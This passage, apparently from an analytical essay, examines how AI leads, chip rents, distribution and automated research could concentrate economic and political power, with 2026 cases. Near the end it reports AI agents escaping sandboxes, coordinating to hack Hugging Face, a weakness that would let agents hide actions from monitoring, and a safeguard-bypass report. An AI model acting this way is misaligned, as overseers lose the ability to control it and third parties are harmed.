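In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would also have to use its AI to build up more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than everyone else combined.

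Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital that could double itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. With a lead of only six months, it would have $64 trillion, about a sixth of the world's total. At the doubling time of one year that Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would need nearly nine years to match the world's total.

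He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because the relevant period begins after an intelligence explosion in software, when AI would be much better at designing robots. The company would still have to keep its monopoly for months, and governments would have to let it become an industrial power despite strong security reasons to intervene. But it is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help competitors catch up.

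### How quickly do followers catch up now?

Sytsma and Forethought both argue that whether a lead lasts depends largely on how quickly others can copy it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months. Amodei describes gaps of no more than a few months among the leading American companies. These gaps are short compared with the leads in Ding's cases, which lasted decades.

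They are also much shorter than the delays in Sytsma's model. Even with his fastest copying, the follower takes about 2.3 years to close half the technology gap if no other force is at work. If it could close half the gap in four months, a would be about −2.1, seven times his fastest value. With the same middling hardware values as before, the hardware loop would then fail even if the leader spent 10 percent of its output on AI infrastructure. That makes dominance through deployment look less likely than in his simulations.

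But the comparison applies only to AI models, while Sytsma's technology gap covers production methods in general, which may be harder to copy. Today's short lags also depend on leaders selling access to their models. A developer that kept its best AI for its own research would give competitors less to learn from.

A fixed lag matters more as progress speeds up, as in the earlier example of two companies three months apart. Davidson's formula describes such a lag, since the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one but reaches each point later. The next table assumes a four-month lag at several steady growth rates, and can apply to economic output or to the efficiency of AI software.

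| Time it takes to double | Size of the leader relative to a follower four months behind |
|---|---|
| 30 years (roughly the economy today) | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 1.26 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | About 400 times |

A four-month lead is hardly noticeable at today's rate of economic growth, but it could decide a conflict if output doubled every month. In Chan and colleagues' model, AI software has a doubling time of two weeks when progress is ten times as fast as today.

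Followers could shorten the four-month lag, though, by using their own AI to copy faster. Training a large model would still take time, and a follower with fewer chips could run fewer copies of an equally good model. Companies would also have to reorganise their work around AI. A follower might therefore match the leader's best model within months but take years to match the leader's use of AI throughout the economy, which Ding thinks is the source of lasting advantages.

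Even a 400-fold lead would be temporary if it came only from a four-month lag. The follower would catch up four months after the leader reached the physical limits of its technology and stopped growing. To make its dominance last, the leader would have to use those months to gain something the follower could not copy. Davidson's main example is energy and materials in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the resources in space while it was ahead could keep its advantage long after everyone else had the same technology.

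## If deployment is decisive, who gains?

If Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work, how companies divide the gain will depend largely on which of them would be hardest to replace. For example, a bank that uses AI to process loan applications needs a developer's model, a compute holder's chips and perhaps a distributor's office software, and it contributes its own records and customers.

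### Why do inventors often lose the profits?

*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986), which introduced a widely used framework for this problem, argues that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to the owners of *complementary assets*. These are the other things a company needs to make and sell the invention, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. If many suppliers offer an asset, the inventor can buy or rent it. If only one or two companies have it, they can demand much of the profit.

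Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* illustrates this with the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use it, which EMI could not provide. The American companies General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could copy the scanner's main features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

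IBM's personal computer sold extremely well, although its technology was unremarkable for 1981. But IBM had bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, and other manufacturers were soon selling compatible machines. Much of the profit then moved to Microsoft and Intel, which shows that an asset that is scarce when a technology is new may not stay scarce.

Teece (2018) adds in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that the pioneers of general-purpose technologies usually keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. He thought AI might become such a technology. He also noted that much deep-learning software was free to use, so a company needed good data and a distinctive product to profit from it.

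Today's frontier developers have more protection than that, because they keep their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Teece describes a similar arrangement in the petrochemical industry, where a company can license a chemical process but keep the design of its catalyst secret. A factory that breaks the contract may lose its supply of the catalyst and have to close. But that threat works only while nobody else sells an equivalent catalyst, and in AI the best open models trail the frontier by only about four months.

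### How much can a developer charge?

A customer will not pay more for a model than the extra benefit it offers over the best alternative, plus the alternative's price. In symbols,

highest price = P + (V − W),

where V is what the customer gains from the developer's model, W is what it would gain from the alternative, and P is the alternative's price.

Suppose a frontier model saves a company $100 on a task, while an open model that costs $5 to run saves it $90. The developer can charge at most $15 of the $100 its model saves, because the open model would leave the company $85 better off. If the open model improves until it saves $98, the limit falls to $7. Better AI can therefore make customers richer while reducing what each developer earns per task.

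Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen quickly. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge test fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens. Developers' revenue still grew, because customers used more AI and moved to better models. But a developer that stopped improving its models would soon be able to charge little for them.

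Prices for the best models can rise when chips are scarce. Before Anthropic agreed to rent chips from SpaceX in May 2026, it had been tightening usage limits and raising prices because it could not keep up with demand, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). It loosened the limits as soon as it announced the deal.

But high demand does not guarantee high profit. OpenAI had about $13 billion of revenue in 2025, but the cost of running its models quadrupled and its margin fell to 33 percent, according to press reports summarised in Particle News' *OpenAI recasts data center strategy as Pentagon clears xAI's Grok*. If that margin is what remains after the cost of serving customers, OpenAI spent about $8.7 billion serving them and presumably paid much of that to the companies that own the chips. The remaining third of its revenue had to help pay for research, training and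 staff.

### How much of the value do users keep?

*Consumer surplus* is the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it for American users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They surveyed users, asking each whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated how many users would keep their access at each price. They then multiplied the average monthly value by the number of users and by 12 to get an annual total.

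| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value of a month's access | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The economists compare the $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion of consumer revenue worldwide in 2025. On these figures, users keep about 92 percent of the combined total and the companies 8 percent. Collis, one of them, had calculated a share of 93 percent for users in 2024.

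The revenue estimate is probably too low for 2026, since it comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner. But even if consumer revenue were three times as high, users would still keep about 80 percent of the benefit.

The size of the surplus is less certain. People may answer differently when they don't have to give anything up, and those who take online surveys may be unusually keen on AI. The average also depends heavily on a minority of users. On the curve implied by the average and median for March 2026, the 29 percent of users who value access at more than $100 a month account for over nine tenths of the surplus. If every user had the median value, the total would be only about $16 billion. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped each person's value at $500, which could make their estimate too low.

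Although some users value AI much more than others, a developer could charge them much higher prices only if its competitors did the same or fell behind. The survey asked about giving up *all* AI tools, and a person who would want $300 to do that might want only a few dollars to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. The average respondent already used 2.6 different tools, and users of different tools did not place significantly different values on AI.

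The surplus has continued to grow, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion in July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so this time the increase came from new users.

The survey leaves out much of the value that businesses get from AI, but uses at home could be an important part of the total. In a study of internet browsing described in UCLA Anderson Review, Blank, Schubert and Zhang found large productivity gains in households, and they expect these gains to make up a substantial share of generative AI's economic impact. A person who finishes an online chore in half the time benefits, but no company necessarily earns anything from it.

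### Can developers turn their models against rivals?

Teece recommends that an inventor with weak protection try to own the complementary assets that matter most. AI developers have followed this strategy in programming. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, so both now compete with companies that build coding tools on top of their models.

One of those companies was Cursor, whose coding tool lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August. It wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026). When the two companies first announced a partnership, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that SpaceX had chips and models and Cursor had distribution. He put Cursor's revenue at $2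 billion a year, so SpaceX paid about 30 times annual revenue. The price suggests that SpaceX valued Cursor's users very highly, although it was also buying a team, data and expected growth.

Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed November 12 as the final date and ruled out giving Cursor any future models, including Astra. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

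OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw from Cursor, which may or may not have influenced the decision. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon.

The threat was weaker than it first appeared, because Cursor had at least one strong alternative. Within hours, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, claimed that OpenAI's models handled only 5 percent of the tool's AI traffic, according to Hart's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026). But Truell had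 an interest in making the loss sound small, and a small share of traffic can include the hardest tasks.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, then reversed its decision to cut off access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that an agreement announced on December 2 gives the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI gets stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

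It is unclear who conceded more. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data center capacity to OpenAI. If either is right, OpenAI's need for customers or chips made it less willing to refuse service.

The protections may still matter a lot, because limits on training with a model's answers could make OpenAI's technology harder to copy. But the companies have published few details, and a contract with one customer can't stop others from copying. The case shows that a developer can use access to its models as a bargaining tool, but it gives little reason to think OpenAI could have forced a large competitor out of the market.

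### Do companies profit from using AI?

A company can keep profiting from its use of AI only if it gains more than its competitors do. Suppose every company in an industry spends $100 to make a product, and AI reduces this to $90. The first company to adopt AI can keep the $10 saving. Once the others catch up, competition pushes the price down towards $90 and customers get most of the benefit. A company with better data or equipment might reduce its cost to $85 and keep about $5 even after everyone else has adopted AI.

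Many deployers own things that a developer would struggle to copy. A hospital has patient records and operating theatres, a bank has customers who trust it with their money, and a retailer has warehouses. If similar AI is available to everyone, these assets may determine who earns the most from it. But they help only if AI works better with them. A large archive of customer emails, for example, is worth little if an ordinary model answers customers as well without it.

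Some companies have clearly benefited from deploying AI. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments with millions of users and products at a large online retailer. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, the retailer added AI to seven customer-facing parts of its business. Sales rose by 0 to 16.3 percent, depending on how much the AI improved on the retailer's existing methods. The retailer kept its prices and other inputs the same, so the extra sales are good evidence of higher productivity.

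The experiments compared customers of the same retailer who did and didn't get the AI features, so they can't show how much the retailer would still have gained if its competitors had introduced similar features. The effects also varied, and some uses had none.

Surveys suggest that such gains have not yet raised profits at most companies. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on productivity.

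AI could make companies more productive without raising their profits if competition forced them to pass the gains on to customers. But the answers in Yotzov and colleagues' survey suggest that most companies have not yet had large productivity gains to pass on. That may change as companies reorganise their work around AI. For now, there is stronger evidence that deployers could gain a great deal than that they already have.

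### What is control of the channel worth?

In the 1980s, makers of computers and software competed for shelf space in a limited number of shops. Teece quotes an industry insider who said, "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are". The modern equivalent of shelf space is a default setting, a button in an office program or a place in a cloud company's online marketplace.

Search engines show how much such a place can be worth. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, according to evidence in the American government's antitrust case against Google. Users could change the setting in seconds, and Google already had the most popular search engine. Apple still received a large share of the income from searches because it controlled access to iPhone users.

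Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model to run Siri. That is about a twentieth of what Google paid Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. The comparison is rough because the products are different, but it is consistent with a market in which good models are easier to get than access to a billion phone users.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' March 2026 survey gives a more mixed picture. Among American users of generative AI, 81 percent used ChatGPT, 55 percent used Gemini, 19 percent used Claude and 16 percent used Grok. Google can promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, which may help explain its second place. But OpenAI led by a wide margin without controlling a phone operating system or an office suite, and Grok came fourth even though Musk also owns the social network X.

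These figures measure users, not revenue or time spent, but they show that a strong product can reach people without a dominant distributor's help. Most people also use more than one tool, so having a default tool does not prevent them from trying another.

Distributors probably have more influence over business customers. A company that already uses Microsoft's office software or Amazon's cloud has approved the supplier's security, connected its data and arranged payment. It would have to do much of this again for a new supplier. The distributor can also include AI in the price of software the company already needs. P in the formula for the highest price is then zero, so a separate developer can charge only for what its model does better.

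Cloud marketplaces both help developers and compete with them. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, lets customers use models from several developers through one account. A small developer can reach large companies this way without building its own sales team. But its customers can switch more easily to another developer's model, and the marketplace owner gets paid whichever model they choose.

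Recent demand for Google's Gemini Enterprise agent platform is some evidence that the business channel is valuable. Google said demand was even higher than it had expected, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in techyes' *X ai* (2026). That statement is Google's own explanation for renting extra chips, and it doesn't show how much of the demand came from existing Google customers.

AI agents could also weaken today's distributors. If employees tell an agent what they want and it operates the office software for them, they may care less which software it uses. The agent's maker would then control access to these users, much as Microsoft gained from an operating system that most customers first got on IBM's computers.

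### Who profits from scarce chips?

Nvidia has so far been one of the clearest winners from the growth of AI. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $89 billion of that came from data centers. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit, which is very high by industrial standards.

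Nvidia earns this money when it sells a chip, whether or not the buyer later finds a profitable use for it. Companies that rent out chips take more of that risk, but some have found eager customers. SpaceX's tenants include several of its competitors in AI:

- Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month, according to Clubic.
- Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029.
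- Reflection, a company that develops open-source AI, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

At these rates, the three would pay SpaceX almost $28 billion a year. Even Google, which has so many chips of its own, made a deal because it needed more to serve its customers. SpaceX earns rent whether those customers choose Claude, Gemini or an open model.

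The rent is not all profit, because chips lose value quickly. Suppose a company spends $100 on AI hardware that loses 30 percent of its value in a year, the rate GATE uses. If the hardware's first-year income is $40 after electricity and other running costs, the profit is $10. The next table shows how the profit changes with that income.

| Change in income after running costs | Income | Loss of value | Profit on $100 of hardware |
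|---|---|---|---|
| 30% higher | $52 | $30 | $22 |
| No change | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| 20% lower | $32 | $30 | $2 |
| 30% lower | $28 | $30 | −$2 |

A modest fall in rents could therefore wipe out the profit. Rents might fall if chipmakers expanded production faster than demand grew, or if more companies bought chips designed by Google and Amazon, which would also hurt Nvidia. More efficient software could mean fewer chips are needed for each task, although people might respond to the lower cost by using much more AI.

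Compute holders also depend on the investors who fund developers, and those investors might lose patience if deployers keep making little profit from AI. The income of Nvidia and the cloud companies is therefore good evidence of who benefits from building AI, but weaker evidence of who will benefit once revenue from deployment has to cover the cost of building it.

### Does widely shared income give anyone power?

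If AI raised profits by $1 trillion a year and 10,000 companies shared this equally, each would gain $100 million, but none could use its share to control the others. A customer who disliked one bank's terms could go to another bank with similar AI. If one company received the whole $1 trillion, it could outbid almost everyone for chips, staff and smaller competitors.

A few deployers already have power that does not come from AI. A region's only hospital can set terms that its patients have to accept because it has no competitor nearby, and an army has the legal authority to use force. AI may strengthen such organisations, but deploying it would give them an advantage over other organisations only if the others could not adopt the same systems.

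Governments can also gain power by taxing income that is spread across the economy. A 25 percent tax on the extra $1 trillion would raise $250 billion a year, which a government could spend on weapons, chips or research. Broad deployment could therefore strengthen a country even if no company within it became dominant, which makes Ding's argument about the spread of technology easier to reconcile with the commercial evidence.

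Concentration in one layer would change this. If one developer's models were far better than all the alternatives, losing access to them would hurt its customers much more. The developer could charge them more, favour its own applications or demand their data. The Cursor dispute would have been very different if Anthropic had had nothing comparable to offer.

A company that controlled most of the available chips could decide which developers could train and sell new models. Contracts limit this power, but not always for long. After the first three months, either SpaceX or Reflection can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. Reflection could look for another supplier, but when chips are scarce it might have to wait or pay much more.

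A dominant distributor would have a less direct kind of power. It could make a good model hard for most people to find, though it could not stop a developer from building one. It could also choose which AI system recommends products, answers political questions or handles a company's confidential records.

Switching costs could create similar power even if several developers have equally good models. Suppose a company has connected one developer's agents to all its records and trained its staff to work with them, and switching to another developer would cost $50 million. The developer could then charge the company almost $50 million more in total before it had good reason to leave. Deployers can reduce this risk by keeping their data and software compatible with several models, but the extra work may seem unnecessary while developers are still competing for their business.

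## If automated research is decisive, who gains?

If automated AI research decides the contest, the developer with the best research model starts in the strongest position. It can use the model internally before anyone outside the company has seen it, without needing customers. This may not make the developer powerful, because competitors may copy its work, other companies may own its chips, and a government can order it to stop.

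### How could a small lead widen?

The table shows how much more valuable a fixed lead could become as progress speeds up, using Chan and colleagues' formula for fully automated research. All the developers have the same number of chips and go through the same stages, but the followers start one or three months after the leader.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's software efficiency (start = 1) | Advantage over a follower three months behind | Advantage over a follower one month behind |
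|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 12 | 13 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 15 | 54 | 4.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 17 | 320 | 10-fold | 2.8-fold |

By month 17, progress is about ten times as fast as today, and the leader can run ten times as many AI researchers on each chip as the follower three months behind can. These figures come from a formula that leaves out shortages of experimental compute and assumes favourable returns to research, so they represent a strong version of the research view.

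Cunningham and colleagues also expect that developers with slightly different technical skills could end up with very different capabilities and power over the world. For example, Anthropic or the US government could have vastly better AI than anyone else. Chan and colleagues explain that this would be dangerous because companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. An actor with secret access to such AI might, for example, use it to persuade a few key officials.

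The delay between leader and follower could also lengthen. In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson suggests that a leader's impressive demonstrations could attract more investment, and that better algorithms would let it get more out of each chip. Either would help it outbid competitors for chips, and losing those chips would slow the competitors down.

Only the best model matters much in this race, because extra copies of a weaker model cannot do tasks that are beyond it. By Benjamin Jones's formula for partly automated research, with GATE's elasticity of about 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks speeds up research at most sixfold, even with unlimited copies. AI that can do 60 percent of the tasks speeds it up by up to tenfold. A leader that sold access to its best model would therefore give up much of its advantage, since competitors could use the model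 for their own research.

A developer that refuses to sell its model loses income, but income matters less once research compounds. If a developer's revenue tripled every year and chip prices stayed the same, it could afford almost five times as many chips after 17 months. In the table, software improves 320-fold over the same period, so the developer could turn customers away and barely slow down. While people still do much of the research or experiments still require new chips, it depends on customers and investors to pay for hardware.

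Automation might also do much less for the leader. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from Amodei's estimate that a single developer's software becomes about four times as efficient each year. If people were already finding most of the useful improvements, automated researchers might raise that yearly gain only to 4.8-fold or eightfold. The essay describes a 40-fold improvement as possible but unlikely.

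At today's pace, a developer with a three-month lead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. Automated research would raise that ratio to 1.5 or 1.7 in the milder cases and 2.5 in the extreme one. In the milder cases, automation would help every developer but would not give the first to automate a decisive lead.

### How would the lead leak?

Ideas are hard to keep secret. Davidson cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training techniques. If leaks shortened a follower's delay from three months to one, the leader's advantage after 17 months would fall from tenfold to less than threefold. But copying would have to speed up along with research, because when software efficiency doubles every two weeks, a method that takes a competitor two months to copy is about four doublings out of date.

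A leader can keep its best model inside the company to stop competitors from training their AI on the model's answers. Hyperdimensional expects almost all of the automated research to take place there anyway. The leader could still sell an older model, whose answers would reveal less.

Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be more serious because the thief could run the leader's best model immediately. The benefit would still depend on how many chips the thief had.

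Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, while AI agents use around 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If AI reached expert level with the same computing power per task as today, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A thief who stole the AI software but had a tenth as many chips could do the work of two million. If the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers, the thief's software would improve only a tenth as fast, and the thief would soon need to steal again to keep up. A state with as many chips as the leader could keep up after a single theft.

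Several developers may also automate their research at about the same time, since Amodei says the leading American companies are a few months apart.

Recent discoveries in cryptography also suggest that no developer has a monopoly on powerful results. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that in December 2026, American security agencies announced that multiple AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. The discoveries need not have come from automated research, and the companies may have found different things, but more than one company was able to make discoveries of this kind.

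If several developers have similar automated researchers, their progress will depend more on how many chips they have and how well they divide them among projects. Hyperdimensional points out that AI rarely comes up with great research ideas, and that dividing computing power between projects involves a lot of internal politics. Both tasks may be harder to automate than programming. Leaks seem likely to stop a leader from staying far ahead through better ideas alone, so the leader would also need secrecy, more chips than its competitors, or both.

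### What could compute holders demand if experiments need chips?

If the need to run experiments limits automated research, extra chips become extremely valuable to a developer. The chip owner's share of that value depends on how close the race is.

Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $6 to the leading developer and $2 to everyone else. If many owners compete to rent out their chips, the leader pays little more than $2 and keeps almost $4. Then suppose a second developer catches up, and the two want more chips than exist. They bid the rent up to almost $6, and the owners get nearly all the value. Chip owners therefore earn most from a close race between developers, while a clear leader can keep more for itself. A single owner of all the chips could charge almost $6 in either case, but nobody owns them all today.

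A chip owner that also develops AI can use its chips itself instead of renting them out. If an hour on a chip is worth $5 to Google DeepMind and Anthropic will pay $6, Google earns more by renting it out. But if Google expected that hour to help Anthropic gain a lasting lead, the extra dollar wouldn't make up for the harm to Google's position, and Google would do better to keep the chip or rent it to a weaker competitor.

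Google and SpaceX made deals that gave competing developers access to chips, which suggests that neither company expected a competitor's automated research to become decisive soon. This evidence is weak, because both companies may have needed the income or thought that the competitor would find chips elsewhere.

Existing contracts limit how quickly owners could take advantage of a shortage. If the 17-month acceleration in the table began in 2027, Google's agreement with SpaceX would outlast it, while Reflection's could end within months. A developer that had not secured chips before the acceleration would probably have to outbid someone else for them.

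### What if the existing chips are enough?

If automated research needs only the chips a developer already has, Nvidia loses much of its leverage over that developer, because it cannot take those chips back.

Companies that rent out chips keep more control, because they can refuse to renew a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, which gives their suppliers this control over them. But a partial loss of chips would do little damage in the fast phase. With software efficiency doubling every two weeks, a developer that lost a tenth of its chips would regain its previous number of AI researchers in about two days, or in two weeks if it lost half. Its suppliers could stop it only by cutting off nearly all of its chips at once, which they are unlikely to do unless a government orders it.

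Demand for chips might remain high even then. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration would probably make investment in computing power and data more profitable, which would attract more money and speed up progress further. More chips would also mean more AI researchers. Compute holders would probably become richer whether or not experiments limit research, but if existing chips were enough, they would lose much of their power to decide which developer wins.

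### When would a developer need factories, customers or permission?

Better software becomes power over others much more easily in some areas than in others.

| Use of better AI | What the developer would still need |
|---|---|
| More AI research | Chips, electricity and a government that allows it |
| Finding weaknesses in software or encryption | Little to find them, but legal authority to exploit them against others |
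| Digital services | Customers and a way to reach them |
| New medicines | Laboratories, patients for trials, official approval and factories |
| Robots and weapons | Materials, energy and factories, and for weapons a state's permission |

Chan and colleagues note that even AI far better than people may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations. If a new medicine takes ten years, two of them for design, it would still take eight years with AI that made the design instantly. The owners of laboratories and factories would therefore keep a strong position until the AI developer could build its own or manage with fewer experiments.

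Factory owners would earn more if AI developers competed. In Davidson's example of American AI instructing workers in German factories, a single American developer could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several developers sold similar services, competition would lower prices and the German companies might keep most of the gains. The leaks that reduced the leader's advantage would therefore also benefit factory owners.

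Distributors would lose the most importance under the research view. Controlling an office suite or a phone's software gives a company no power over a developer that uses its best AI only for research. The developer would need a distributor to earn a lot of money quickly or reach much of the public.

Cyberattack and codebreaking are the main exceptions to the need for physical assets. A new way to break encryption works immediately, whereas defenders have to replace the broken encryption in many separate systems. The American agencies did not consider the December discoveries an immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency still told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption.

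Chan and colleagues think AI could help attackers and defenders equally quickly in cyberspace, although slow organisations may delay the defence. They worry more about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to make and administer each vaccine. A developer could therefore have the means to do great harm well before it could run an industrial economy. But a company that used those means would break the law in a country whose government could seize its data centers, so they would be more useful to a state, or to a company working with one.

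### How could a government direct or stop the research?

A government can reach automated research through the company, its staff or its data centers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside experts to test AI before a developer uses it internally, or limiting how much its capabilities may increase in a given period. They also suggest working with data center operators to prepare ways to pause particular research programs. That last option would be easier to enforce because a frontier developer needs large data centers, which are few and hard to hide.

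The government would first have to know that AI research was accelerating inside a company. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws either do not properly cover companies' internal AI research or do not specify what they must measure. Officials might therefore learn about an acceleration only after the developer had gained much of its advantage.

State control would not necessarily restore the balance of power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to pick a winner by slowing every other company. AI that did the work of officials could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize or keep power. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid progress might briefly give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture institutions permanently.

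A government's authority also ends at its borders. If the United States stopped its own developers, foreign competitors would gain time to catch up. If it let them continue, a rival state that feared falling hopelessly behind might threaten or carry out an attack before the gap became too large.

### How free were developers in 2026?

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could stop a developer from selling its best models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order gave no details of the security concern.

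The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on how to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it shut both models off for all customers. Anthropic argued that competing models could find the same weaknesses. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the order and Anthropic added a filter to block the technique.

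The order interrupted sales for nearly three weeks, but it did not cover Anthropic's American staff, who could in principle have kept using the models for research. If automated research is decisive, an order against internal use would have been much more damaging. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a developer that stopped for 19 days would lose about six months of progress at today's pace.

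Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted American organisations that work on cybersecurity or critical infrastructure. Such restrictions make misuse harder, but they also keep the strongest capabilities with the developer and a few partners. Chan and colleagues say the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, so restricted release may protect the public from criminals while increasing the developer's advantage over everyone else.

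In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, after blocking internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This shows that a leading developer can tolerate a short pause. But if a developer with a three-month lead paused for one month while its closest competitor continued, its advantage in the last row of the first table would fall from tenfold to about sixfold.

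The developers' own AI may limit them more than their competitors do. Chan and colleagues recount that in July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer that cannot trust its automated researchers has to either supervise them closely, which slows research, or risk that they sabotage the next model or escape its control.

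Outsiders had little say over OpenAI's restart. The company announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

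The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers training and deployment. It commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

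The companies met officials again on December 3 and agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures could make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous failure from its own board, but they do not limit how fast its AI may improve or how far it may automate its research.

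The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has more power to demand information. Baker Botts expects the commission's investigation of several leading AI companies to compel testimony from executives and the release of documents. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

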